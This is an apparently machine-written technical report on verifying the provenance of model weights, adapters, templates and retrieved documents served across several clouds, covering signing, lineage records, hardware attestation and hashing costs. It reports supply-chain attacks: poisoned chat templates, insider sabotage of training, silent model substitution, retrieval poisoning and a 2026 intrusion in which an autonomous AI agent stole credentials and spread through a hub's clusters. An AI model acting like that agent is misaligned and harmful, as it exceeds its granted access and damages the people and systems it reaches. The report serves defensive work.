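# Real-time provenance verification of data and model artifacts across distributed cloud compute

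## What has to be verified when a model is served from several clouds

Provenance verification for an AI model in service means checking where the files used to produce an answer came from and whether they are the files the customer expects. Software publishers have long done something similar by signing their releases, so that the buyer's computer can check the signature before installing them. Verification is harder for language models because the files are enormous, several companies usually contribute to them, and they often run on a machine the customer doesn't own, so the customer never holds the files that need checking.

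Here, an artifact is any file or data set that affects a model's answer. Its provenance is who made it, from what, and by which steps. Integrity is a narrower property, which an artifact has if it has not changed since a stated time, whoever made it.

### One answer and the files behind it

Suppose a developer uploads a language model to a model hub, a public site that stores and distributes models. The model has 70 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. At 16 bits each, they take up 140 GB. A medical software firm downloads the weights and fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on clinical notes. The firm then quantises the result to 8 bits, rounding each weight to fit into one byte, which halves the file to 70 GB. It also trains an adapter for cardiology, a small set of extra weights that the serving software loads on top of the main ones.

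Two companies, Cloud A and Cloud B, each run copies of the finished model, and a service called a router forwards each request to one of them. The firm's application fetches passages from a library of drug guidelines, which the firm keeps with a third company, Cloud C, and adds them to the prompt. When a hospital doctor asks for the highest safe dose of a heart drug for a patient with failing kidneys, the answer that arrives a few seconds later depends on everything in this table.

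| Artifact | Who controls it | Where someone could swap or alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights, 140 GB | Developer, then the hub | Upload, storage on the hub, download by the medical firm |
| Clinical notes for fine-tuning | Medical firm | Collection and cleaning, before training starts |
| Fine-tuned weights, 70 GB | Medical firm, then Clouds A and B | Quantisation, the copy to each cloud, cloud storage, loading into GPU memory |
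| Cardiology adapter | Medical firm, then Clouds A and B | The copy to each cloud, and every later moment at which a server loads it |
| Tokenizer (splits text into units) and chat template (wraps each prompt in the format the model expects) | Developer, sometimes the medical firm | Any handover of the weights, since these files travel with them |
| Configuration, including the system prompt | Medical firm and each serving provider | An edit on a running server |
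| Container image (the serving software, packed to start as one unit) | Open-source projects, then whoever builds the image | Package registry, build, image registry |
| Router software and routing rules | Router's operator | Software update, change of rules |
| Retrieved documents and their search index | Guideline publishers, the medical firm, Cloud C | Entry into the library, storage, the trip to the prompt |

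The hospital controls none of this and sees only the paragraph. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the term "intermediated deployment" for an arrangement with a reseller or gateway in the middle. They point out that the customer cannot verify which model it gets without additional mechanisms. The router could also misreport which cloud it used.

### Who might tamper

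The hub is an obvious target, because one bad file there reaches everyone who downloads it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion into the best-known hub in July of that year. An autonomous AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face did not then know which model drove the agent, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models were involved. Hugging Face found no evidence that the attacker had altered public models or datasets, and its check of its own container images and packages found no tampering. But a downloader had to trust Hugging Face's findings about a model unless the developer had signed the weights with a key that the hub did not hold.

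A hub can also distribute a malicious model while working as designed. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that in November 2026 security researchers at malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five rigged to infect the user's computer. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times. The attack used the chat template, which a check on the weights alone would miss.

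An insider can tamper with a model without first having to steal access. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed someone who "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models. Fortune (2024) reported social-media claims that a trainee had injected code and altered parameters on a group of GPU machines. The company said the interference did not affect the project or its business and that rumoured losses of tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated, according to Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. But the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million), so the true damage is hard to judge.

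In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) use such insider attacks to argue for rechecking artifacts regularly, ideally before every use. The ByteDance case probably supports a narrower conclusion. Rechecking would detect edits to a stored copy of the weights between two stages of training, but it would not detect code that corrupts the training itself, because the first fingerprint of the finished model would be taken after the corruption.

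Cloud B could cheat without any break-in by rounding the firm's weights again, from 8 bits to 4. The weights would shrink to about 35 GB and take up half the GPU memory, while the price stayed the same. Substitution of some kind does seem to happen. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit in which Gao and colleagues tested nine commercial providers of four of Meta's openly published Llama models. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the outputs followed a different distribution from those of Meta's reference weights, so a customer who picked one of the 31 at random had about a one-in-three chance of getting something other than the published model. This doesn't prove fraud, because a bug in the serving software could have the same effect, and the figure is now more than two years old.

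The document library may be the easiest target, since an attacker only needs to get some text into it. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment called PoisonedRAG, in which planting five malicious texts per target question among millions of documents produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. In the hospital's case, a single false line about kidney function might be enough, and every check on the model itself would still pass.

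### Four questions

Checks on these artifacts can answer four different questions, and it is easy to take an answer to one for an answer to another:

- Is the artifact unchanged?
- Who made it?
- How did they make it?
- Is it the one in use now?

A case from October 2026 shows the difference between them. LiteLLM is open-source software that many developers use to route requests among model providers, as the router does in the example. On 21 October its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, in LiteLLM's words. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the cause to a master key that the company had exposed in a public repository in May and never revoked. Starting with that key, the attacker gained control of the company's code repositories, pointed the pipeline at a different source repository and approved the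 release from stolen accounts. The package stayed on Python's public index for about two hours, and the cloud-security company Wiz put the downloads at about 49,000, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

A user who checked that release would have found, correctly, that it had not changed since publication and that LiteLLM had signed it. The fault was that the right pipeline had packaged the wrong source code. To detect this, a user would have needed a trustworthy record of the source repository and a rule specifying which repository to expect. Users would also have had to check separately whether they were running the release. A hospital supplier could have read every bulletin about version 1.107.0 and still not known which of its servers were running it.

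Quantisation raises the same difficulty without an attacker. Rounding the weights changes the whole file, so the developer's signature on the 140 GB of base weights cannot be used to verify the 70 GB that the clouds receive. The medical firm has to sign its own file and state what it started from, and somebody then has to decide whether to believe that statement. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) counts the producers of artifacts among the possible adversaries because a producer may omit some of what went into a model, for instance to get round a regulation.

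The hospital cares most about what is in use now, and from outside that is very hard to establish. Zhou and colleagues define it by behaviour. Let $M^*$ be the model in the contract and $S$ whatever actually answers. Then for every request $x$ in the customer's workload the provider must keep to

$$D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon$$

where $S(x)$ and $M^*(x)$ are probability distributions over complete answers, $D$ is an agreed measure of the distance between them, and $\epsilon$ leaves room for the small numerical differences that batching and different hardware cause. Under this definition Cloud B may run any file it likes, provided that its answers come out with nearly the right probabilities. A comparison of files is stricter, and would reject a harmless change of format. The behavioural condition has its own drawback: one answer is a single draw from a distribution, so the doctor who reads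 one paragraph has no way to test it. (A second condition, on billing, requires that the provider charge the published price for the text units it really processed.)

### The basic tools

A cryptographic hash function computes a short, fixed-length digest from a file of any size. The common function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest. Changing one bit in a 70 GB file produces a completely different digest, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same digest or construct a file to match a given one. So if Cloud A's copy of the weights hashes to the value that the medical firm recorded, it is the same file. The expected value must come from somewhere safe, because a hub that stores a model and its digest together offers no protection against an intruder who can rewrite both.

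A digital signature ties a digest to the holder of a key. The medical firm keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. It signs the 32-byte digest, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact digest. The signature is equally valid if a thief made it with the stolen key, or if it came from a pipeline that signs whatever reaches it.

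Ordinary hashing processes a file in sequence, while a Merkle tree lets many processors hash parts of it at the same time. The software divides the file into blocks, hashes each block separately, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single digest, the root, represents the whole file. The 70 GB file divides into 70,000 blocks of 1 MB, which makes the tree 17 levels high. If one block changes, the software needs to recompute only the 17 digests on the path from that block to the root. A verifier can check a single block against the root with 17 neighbouring digests and none of the other data.

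All of this concerns files on disk, which may differ from what a processor is executing. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor or virtual machine that the host's operator cannot read or alter, if the hardware works as specified. With one, Cloud B's administrators could not change the weights in memory after loading. However, researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from TEEs through side channels such as timing. A TEE also protects whatever is loaded into it, even if the contents were already bad. Customers also need the provider's help to use one. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, customers could deploy 20 without that help, and none of those 20 relied on hardware or cryptography.

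Remote attestation lets a distant party learn what a TEE contains. As the machine starts, the hardware measures the software it loads by computing a digest of it, and software inside the TEE can then measure the weights. The hardware signs these measurements with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. A verifier checks the signature and compares each measurement with a reference value, the digest it expects. The verifier also sends a fresh random number for the hardware to include in the signed evidence, so that Cloud B can't pass off old but valid evidence as current. The hospital then has to trust the manufacturer and whoever supplied the reference values, but it relies much less on Cloud B.

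### When to check

Whether a check works in real time depends on when it runs and whether a failure can still block the answer. Checks can run at four cadences.

A check at load runs as a server copies the weights from storage into GPU memory, at start-up and whenever a cloud adds machines to meet demand. The server has to move the 70 GB then anyway, and one check covers every request until the next restart. Gan and Ghodsi design for checks at load, assuming an adversary who can tamper with an artifact at any point until it reaches GPU memory. They don't address later changes, which fall into the time-of-check gap, the interval between checking an artifact and using it.

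The hospital's software can require fresh evidence at the start of a session, before it sends any patient data. This adds a delay only once in a session that may last an hour. If requests go through a router, however, it may split one session across both clouds, and evidence from Cloud A does not apply to a question sent to Cloud B.

Some facts are determined separately for each request: which cloud received it, which adapter the server applied, and which passages the library returned. The passages run to only a few pages, which take well under a millisecond to hash. Hashing 70 GB again for every request would take far longer.

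Checks after the fact, such as log audits or statistical tests on stored answers, come too late to be real-time, because the doctor has already read the dose. But they can use information that nobody had earlier. The malicious LiteLLM release went out at about 11:40 UTC, and the company noticed shortly before 13:00. A server that installed it at 12:00 would have passed a signature check at load and at the start of each session for the next hour. From about 13:00, a session check against an updated list of permitted versions could have rejected that server, but only the logs could show which requests it had already handled.

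## Signing a model and recording how it was made

Model signing gives customers a set of expected digests whose source they can check. The producer hashes the model's files, lists the digests and signs the list. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed an open format for this, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), within the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes OMS as a way to verify weights, configuration, tokenizer and data sets as one unit.

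Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why older signing methods suit language models badly. A publisher can sign a release as a single package, as Linux distributors do with an installation disc, but then a one-line change to the configuration means signing and distributing the entire 70 GB release again. Signing every file separately avoids this, but lets anyone combine files from different releases. An attacker could pair this month's weights with last year's chat template, and both signatures would be valid.

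### From files to a signed manifest

The OMS tool starts by hashing each file, with SHA-256 or a similar function called BLAKE2. Several processors can share the work, and a user who needs only some of the files can check just those. The tool then writes the paths and digests into a manifest. For the medical firm's 8-bit model, the manifest would look roughly like this (a schematic version with invented names and digests):

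```
weights-1-of-4.safetensors   sha256  9c1e...a07b
weights-2-of-4.safetensors   sha256  41d8...5e3c
weights-3-of-4.safetensors   sha256  e70f...19b2
weights-4-of-4.safetensors   sha256  0ba6...c4d1
tokenizer.json               sha256  77f3...8a90
chat_template.jinja          sha256  d25c...6e1f
config.json                  sha256  1f94...b3e8
system_prompt.txt            sha256  a86b...20c7
```

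These eight lines cover 70 GB, and any file not listed in them is unprotected. Many publishers sign only the weights or the packaged software, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) shows that an attacker can then use the unsigned templates and metadata. Signing only the main network's weights can also leave a gap, because some recent models keep part of what they learned in large lookup tables beside the main network. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found in *BADENGRAM* that an unchanged main network is no evidence that the rest of the model is intact.

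The tool places the manifest in an in-toto statement, a standard document that ties named files to digests and has room for further claims. In-toto is an open framework for recording who carried out which step in making a piece of software. The tool then puts the statement and its signature in one Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), and wraps the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds what others need to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. The finished file sits next to the model and doesn't change the model's files, so the method works with any model format.

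### Keys, identities and the log

The medical firm can sign with an ordinary private key, with or without a certificate, but it must then guard that key for as long as customers trust it. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a short-lived certificate. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes this procedure for training pipelines.

When training ends, the firm's pipeline uses OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons, to obtain a token that identifies it. It also generates a single-use key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity for just long enough to sign one model. The pipeline signs the manifest, then records the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's public, append-only transparency log.

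The certificate will have expired by the time Cloud A checks the signature, so Cloud A needs evidence that the firm signed before then. The log entry's timestamp provides this, and the bundle includes a proof that the entry is in the log, so the signature stays checkable for years. The log also lets a company see every signature that anyone makes in its name. A rogue insider can still sign a model, but not secretly, and the company will notice only if somebody there is watching the log. Sigstore therefore overstates the protection when it claims that an insider cannot release a model as if the company had signed it.

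To verify the model, Cloud A gives the tool the folder of files, the signature file, the identity it expects and the provider that vouches for that identity. The tool checks the certificate, the log entry and the signature, hashes the files again (the slow step for a model this large) and compares every digest with the manifest. Any mismatch makes verification fail. When Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite models and then deleted its configuration file, the tool reported a signature mismatch.

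Cloud A has to choose the expected identity carefully. If it accepts any valid signature, an attacker with an email account can supply one. Even the right identity is not enough if it belongs to a pipeline an attacker has redirected, as in the LiteLLM case.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises producers to sign a model as soon as it is trained, since an insider could alter it before publication. It recommends that producers sign again at publication, and that users verify the model after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory.

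### Who signs, and who checks

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of the signing software on 4 April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The written specification followed in June. Earlier, in March 2025, NVIDIA began signing all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it calls itself the first major model hub to do so.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows the "signed" badge on a 131 GB copy of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. Users verify the catalogue's models with NVIDIA's certificate, so a successful check establishes that NVIDIA published this copy. To confirm that it matches Meta's release, users would need Meta's signature; otherwise, they have to trust NVIDIA. NVIDIA instructs users to download the certificate from its catalogue service. An intruder who controlled that service might replace the model, signature and certificate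 together, and only users who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice.

Kaggle, Google's hub for models and data sets, has tried signing models on the author's behalf. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the author uploads a model as usual, and the hub obtains a short-lived certificate in the author's name, signs the model and displays the result. The case study refers to OMS as part of Kaggle, but it describes only a prototype in detail. Because the hub both confirms who the author is and does the signing, an intruder with enough control over the hub could sign as anybody. The log would preserve evidence of this, but a downloader who checked the signature would see nothing wrong.

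Nobody seems to have published a 2026 count of signed public models. The closest study is *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which covered Hugging Face and registries for ordinary software and container images. It found that registries get more signatures when they require them and better signatures when they supply the tools, and that maintainers who start signing tend to continue. If the same is true of models, signing at upload is more promising than relying on each author to remember to run a command.

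Signature checking lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) studies how servers fetch models in Kubernetes, the common system for running software across many machines. It found that producers have made real use of signing but that signature checks are enforced only manually where servers download the files. Cloud B could therefore load a signed model at every start-up for a year without anything checking the signature.

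### Why an adapted model loses its signature

Like quantisation, fine-tuning, merging and sharding produce files that the developer's signature can't verify. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and therefore the files. Merging combines two or more models, often by averaging their weights, and the result matches none of the original models' manifests. Sharding leaves the value of every weight unchanged, but it cuts the weight files into different pieces, perhaps one for each GPU, so every digest changes.

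*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a different hashing method that would help with sharding. It computes a digest for each tensor (one table of weights) and builds a Merkle tree from those digests in a fixed order, so an operator could move whole tensors between files without changing the root. Splitting a single tensor across several GPUs, which operators of large models do routinely, would still change the root.

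No such method exists for the other changes, and CoSAI's rule is that whoever derives a model must sign the result again. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every transformation also requires new hashing. The new signature protects the file from then on, but it breaks the link to the original developer.

### A lineage of records

The usual repair is to have each producer sign a provenance record with every artifact. The record contains the artifact's digest, a description of the step that produced it, and the digests of the records of its inputs. CoSAI calls this signature chaining. In the running example the chain could look like this:

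| Record | Signer | What it covers | Records whose digests it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Developer | Base model, 140 GB | Training-data record, if there is one |
| R2 | Medical firm | Clinical notes | None |
| R3 | Medical firm | Fine-tuned model at 16 bits | R1, R2 |
| R4 | Medical firm | 8-bit model, 70 GB | R3 |
| R5 | Medical firm | Cardiology adapter | R4, and a record of the adapter's training data |
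| R6 | Cloud B | Weights in pieces for its GPUs | R4 |

With $H$ for the hash function and $M_4$ for the manifest of the 8-bit model, R4 is

$$R_4 = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{firm}}\big(H(M_4),\ \text{quantisation step},\ H(R_3)\big)$$

A verifier matches the files on Cloud B to R6, fetches R4, confirms that its digest is the one in R6, checks R4's signature, and continues this way back to R1. If the developer later rewrites R1, its digest will no longer match the value in R3. R3 fixes which files went in and also contains the digest of R1. That digest matters because two parties could publish conflicting accounts of the same 140 GB, and it commits the firm to one of them. The clinical notes can stay private because R3 needs only the digest of their record.

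The chain establishes who claimed what and in which order, but not whether the claims are true. CoSAI distinguishes claims of integrity (model X has this digest), of provenance (model X came from process P with inputs I) and of other properties, such as a test score. Each is qualified by "as attested by identity A". The medical firm could fine-tune a different model and still write R1's digest into R3. To catch that, someone must repeat the step, or hardware must attest that it happened as described.

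### Checking a quantisation by repeating it

Quantisation ought to be the easiest step to repeat, since it is arithmetic on a file. Ordinary software shows how far this can go. In continuous tests by Debian, a Linux distribution, more than 96% of packages come out identical to the byte when built twice under deliberately varied conditions. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked how many quantised models an outsider could reproduce in this way. They write the quantised file as

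$$Q = T(W, \theta, C, M;\ E)$$

Here $T$ is the quantisation program and $W$ the source weights. The recipe $\theta$ fixes the number format for each tensor, and the program uses the calibration data $C$ to determine which weights matter most. $M$ is the tokenizer, chat template and other non-weight parts. $E$ is the environment, meaning the program's version, the compiler that built it, the compiler's settings and the type of processor.

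In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. Two contained no usable file. None of the other 198 recorded the build environment, so an outsider could not reproduce any of them from the records alone. This result was almost inevitable because GGUF has no field for the build environment. Nineteen model cards did name the llama.cpp release, and the source weights and any calibration data were publicly available for up to 148 repositories.

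The files are more reproducible than the zero suggests. Liu and Tsai tried to regenerate eight of them, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four models from one publisher. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they matched one file. With two more details, they matched seven on ordinary x86 processors. Those details were a compiler setting and the exact recipe, since "Q4_K_M" on a card did not show which tensors the publisher had kept at higher precision.

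The compiler setting can change a digest by changing how the program rounds. To compute $a \times b + c$, some builds round once at the end, and others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The results differ in the last digit at most, but the program uses them to search for the best scale for each small block of weights. When two scales are nearly tied, that digit can determine which one the program chooses, so the stored bytes can differ even though both machines are working correctly. In one test, turning off single rounding made two different kinds of processor produce identical output in all four formats. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 0.06%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The change that would fix this in llama.cpp was still awaiting approval in September 2026.

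Calibration data were harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one set from the text the publisher had linked, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 5 parts in 100,000, but these differences changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors after quantisation. A verifier therefore needs the publisher's calibration file, and the signed record must contain that file's digest.

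The medical firm has an advantage here because llama.cpp's plain 8-bit format requires no search for scales. In the same test, that format was the only one of the four to match across processors without changing settings. But the firm serves its model from GPUs in two clouds, and Liu and Tsai did not test the quantisation tools made for GPUs.

Repeating the whole step takes time and needs the source weights, so it is tempting to check only a random sample of blocks. Suppose a model has $N$ blocks and an attacker has changed $m$ of them. A verifier who checks $k$ blocks at random finds at least one change with probability

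$$P = 1 - \binom{N-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k} \ \ge\ 1 - e^{-km/N}$$

The firm's 70 billion weights make about 273 million blocks of 256. If the attacker changed 1,000 blocks, checking about 820,000 blocks, or 0.3% of the model, gives a 95% chance of detection. If the attacker changed only one block, a 95% chance requires checking 95% of the model. The size of the differences isn't a safe guide either, because Liu and Tsai found that a small, well-aimed edit could be mistaken for ordinary rounding noise.

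They instead recommend that the party quantising the model sign a record of all five inputs, and that independent rebuilders repeat the quantisation in full and publish each match or mismatch in a transparency log. A cloud about to load the model would then only have to look up the result.

### Atlas: records signed inside protected hardware

Fine-tuning takes much more computation to repeat than quantisation, and the firm's clinical notes are confidential. Atlas, a framework from Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel, instead uses hardware attestation to verify the step as it runs. It is the most complete design of its kind for the whole path from data to deployment, but it is still a prototype.

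Each company that processes a model adds an Atlas client to its pipeline. In the prototype, much of this client is a metadata sidecar, a small container that runs beside the training job and observes it through Kubeflow, a common tool for managing such jobs. The sidecar hashes everything the job reads and writes, and tracks which data set led to which checkpoint and which checkpoint led to which model. The job runs in a TEE, out of reach of the cloud's staff. When the job finishes, the client collects the digests, the settings and the TEE's measurements in a provenance record and signs it with a key that the TEE generated. The record also contains the digest of each verified input's record, which links the records into a chain.

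The records go into a transparency log, which Spoczynski and colleagues built by extending Rekor. The log also stores reference values for the artifacts and for the software that processes them. Its basic structure is an append-only Merkle tree. A model that passes through many pipelines, or through the same one every month, would produce a very large tree, so Atlas can give each pipeline or cycle its own tree and embed each tree's root in the root of the next. A verifier can then follow the history from root to root without searching everything in between.

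Verification happens in stages whenever a pipeline takes in an artifact. When the medical firm's fine-tuning job requests the base model, the verification service first checks that the expected party signed the record and that the file matches its reference value. Next it checks the TEE's evidence that the earlier pipeline ran the expected software. Finally it traces the lineage back as far as the firm's policy requires. A failure at any point can stop the job before it uses the file. The service caches what it has verified, so it doesn't have to hash all the weights again when one configuration file changes.

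Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype by fine-tuning BERT, a small, older language model, and BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. They used versions of the reranker built on two models of about 2 billion parameters. Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mostly for generating manifests. Caching and parallel processing cut verification latency by up to 50% compared with an unoptimised version of the prototype.

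The authors call these tests preliminary and report percentages without absolute times. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, so a first check of the firm's 70 GB would take over 17 times as long as one of a 4 GB model. The prototype also depends on Intel's TEE for CPUs, but large models are trained mostly on GPUs, for which the authors found TEE support still immature in 2025. For convenience, they put the verification service inside the sidecar. A real deployment would have to move it out so that the component that writes the records does not also verify them.

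Atlas assumes that the log's operator and the verifiers are honest, and it does not cover side-channel or physical attacks on the hardware. Under those assumptions, it prevents a false claim that an ordinary signature allows. The firm could no longer name R1 as its starting point after loading a different model, because the TEE would have recorded the digest of what the job read.

### What the other formats record

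Several groups have designed records for the same purpose, with different things in mind. The table compares what each has a place for.

| Format | Model files | How they came about | Training data | Quantisation | Single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMS | Digest of every file | Not yet | Only as files in the manifest | No | No |
| SLSA provenance | Digest of the product | Builder, instructions, parameters, environment | As dependencies, with digests | Room for details, none required | No |
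| AI bill of materials | Name, version, licence | Some training settings | Names of data sets | No details required | No |
| C2PA guidance | Digest of every file | Base model and data as "ingredients" | Digests, by data set or part | Not addressed | Yes, with the model as an ingredient |
| IETF draft of March 2026 | Digest of the weights | Identifier of the training run | Merkle root over all documents | Digests of source, result and tool; error per layer | A signature on each |

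SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) comes from conventional software, where a build server turns source code into a program. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes SLSA records as in-toto statements inside DSSE envelopes, the same wrapping that OMS uses, so one tool can in principle read both. A trustworthy SLSA record would have identified the source repository that LiteLLM's users needed to check. For quantised models, Liu and Tsai conclude that SLSA can already record the calibration file and the environment, but that someone needs to write a profile making them compulsory.

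A bill of materials is an inventory. It helps a company find every product that contains a faulty part, and many such inventories are unsigned lists compiled after the fact. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated 97,940 of them with a standard tool, for models with more than 100 downloads, and scored them for completeness. The average was 54.31 out of 100. Even that is generous, since every inventory earned the 20 points for required fields such as a serial number. Documentation specific to AI reached 19.5% of its maximum, and about 39% of the inventories named any data set. Almost all had a description field, but only 211 contained a meaningful description. (A tool called AIBoMGen takes a sounder approach and produces signed inventories during training.)

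The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) designed its format to show where photographs and videos come from, and Atlas uses the format for its records. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats a fine-tuned model as a product with two ingredients, the base model and the new data, and recommends a separate record for each training checkpoint. It is the only one of the five to discuss adapters in detail. An adapter's record must list the base model, because the adapter is useless without it. When the two run together, a publisher can present the adapter as a fine-tuned model or the pair as a team of models, but C2PA has not yet decided how to record teams. This affects the hospital because its answers come from the 8-bit model and the cardiology adapter together.

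Sharif's draft is the most ambitious. It links signed records for training data, weights, quantisation and deployment, and ends with a signature covering each answer and the digest of its request. The hospital's software could check that signature as the answer arrived. But the draft has little standing. One person submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, which has not adopted it. The March version expired on 2 October 2026, and Liu and Tsai cite a successor from August.

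The draft also has technical gaps. Its sample records have no field for a tokenizer or chat template, so someone could alter either without changing the signed digest of the full-precision weights. For quantised models, it asks verifiers to reject layers with unusually large errors, but a small, targeted edit can pass that kind of test. It requires a digest of the quantisation tool, but as Liu and Tsai point out, a digest identifies the program without showing how to build an equivalent one on another machine. The sample record for training data includes a field stating that all documents are licensed. A signature shows who made that statement, but the draft provides no way to test it.

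### What a valid record leaves open

Signatures and lineage can identify the responsible party, which is very useful after an incident, but they are much less useful for judging whether a model is safe. If someone had slipped false dosages into the clinical notes before the firm hashed them, R2 to R6 would all be valid, and Atlas would accurately record the training on bad data. The same would be true if a developer prepared base weights that misbehave only after quantisation. Liu and Tsai exclude such attacks from their method's scope, since an honest quantisation of malicious weights reproduces perfectly. CoSAI likewise warns that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Its remedy for a false claim is to trust that signer less in future, but a doctor may already have acted on the model's answer.

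A missing record is harder to deal with than a false one, because nobody has made a claim they can be held to. If the developer never signed the base model, the medical firm can sign a statement that it downloaded files with certain digests from a certain page on a certain day. That protects everyone downstream against later changes, but it cannot show what the developer intended to release. A third party can occasionally supply the missing evidence by repeating a step, but only if the step is deterministic and its inputs survive, which rules out training runs whose data are secret or lost. Liu and Tsai repeated one model's conversion from the original developer's weights and obtained exactly the 16-bit file that another publisher had distributed.

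Operators therefore have to decide how to handle incomplete chains, and CoSAI expects them to fall back on partial verification when a supplier's records have gaps. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model (some of the others have no parent to name) and 7.1% named a training data set. These are unsigned tags that anyone can type. A stricter policy that required even an unsigned training data tag would currently exclude about 93% of the models on the hub.

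## Checking weights as they load and while the model runs

Each time Cloud A or Cloud B starts another copy of the medical firm's 8-bit model, the server loading it has to hash 70 GB to check it against its signed manifest. Requests are often already queuing by then, so operators will be tempted to turn off a slow check.

### Splitting up the hash

SHA-256 works through a file in blocks of 64 bytes. For each block $b_i$ it computes

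$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, b_i)$$

where $f$ is a fixed scrambling function, $h_{i-1}$ is the 32-byte result of the previous step, and the last $h_i$ is the digest. A processor can't start on $b_i$ until it has $h_{i-1}$, so a second processor would have nothing to do. The 70 GB file takes about 1.1 billion of these steps in a row. A server core with built-in SHA instructions manages roughly 2 GB per second, so the whole file takes 35 seconds.

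With a Merkle tree, the software can cut the file into eight shards of 8.75 GB and have eight cores hash one each, in about 4.4 seconds. Combining the eight digests into a root takes microseconds. More cores would cut the time further, but only while the data arrive fast enough. If the server hashes the weights as they stream past on their way to the GPU, the total time is roughly

$$T \approx \max\left(\frac{S}{n r},\ \frac{S}{B_{\text{storage}}},\ \frac{S}{B_{\text{link}}}\right)$$

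where $S$ is the size of the model, $n$ the number of cores, $r$ the rate of one core, and the two $B$s are the speeds of the storage and of the link to the GPU. If the server reads the file once to hash it and again to load it, the times add up instead.

Eight cores can hash 16 GB per second, but storage often can't supply data that fast. The package page for *tensorizer 2.12.1* (2026), a fast model loader from the GPU rental company CoreWeave, gives about 5 GB/s for a 20 GB model over a 40-gigabit network. At that rate, the firm's model of roughly 70 GB takes 14 seconds to arrive, and three cores are enough to hash it as it does. The link to the GPU is faster. Intel's *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* puts PCIe 5.0, a common connection between processor and GPU, at 32 GB/s, which would move the whole model in 2.2 seconds. The 32 GB/s figure is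 probably too low, since a full 16-lane slot carries about twice as much in each direction.

Measurements on real models are consistent with this. In an early benchmark of its signing tool, Sigstore signed Falcon-7B, a 14 GB model, in 12.2 seconds with a method that gained little from extra cores. Splitting the work into 1 GB shards across 48 virtual CPUs took 2.1 seconds. On a machine with two virtual CPUs, both methods took about two minutes. That machine had only 4 GB of memory and processed little more than 0.1 GB per second, so a slow disk was probably the cause. Each figure comes from a single run.

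Shard size also affects hashing time. In *add shard benchmark experiment*, a proposed change to the same tool, Schrock (2025) hashed Falcon-7B in 10.0 seconds with 1 MB shards, 1.6 seconds with 2 GB shards and 7.3 seconds with 10 GB shards. Very small shards add overhead, and very large ones leave most cores idle. But for Llama 3.1 405B, which takes up 2.2 TB, the time stayed near 1,940 seconds (32 minutes) for almost every shard size, because the disk could deliver only about 1.1 GB per second. Small shards also increased that model's manifest to about 700 MB, compared with 0.5 MB for 2 GB shards. Schrock's follow-up, *change default shard size to 1GB* (2025), replaced the default of 1 MB and made hashing between 5% and 87% faster, depending on the model.

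None of this is necessary for small artifacts. If the cardiology adapter is 200 MB, a single core can hash it in a tenth of a second, so a server can check the adapter on every load.

### Hashing on the GPU

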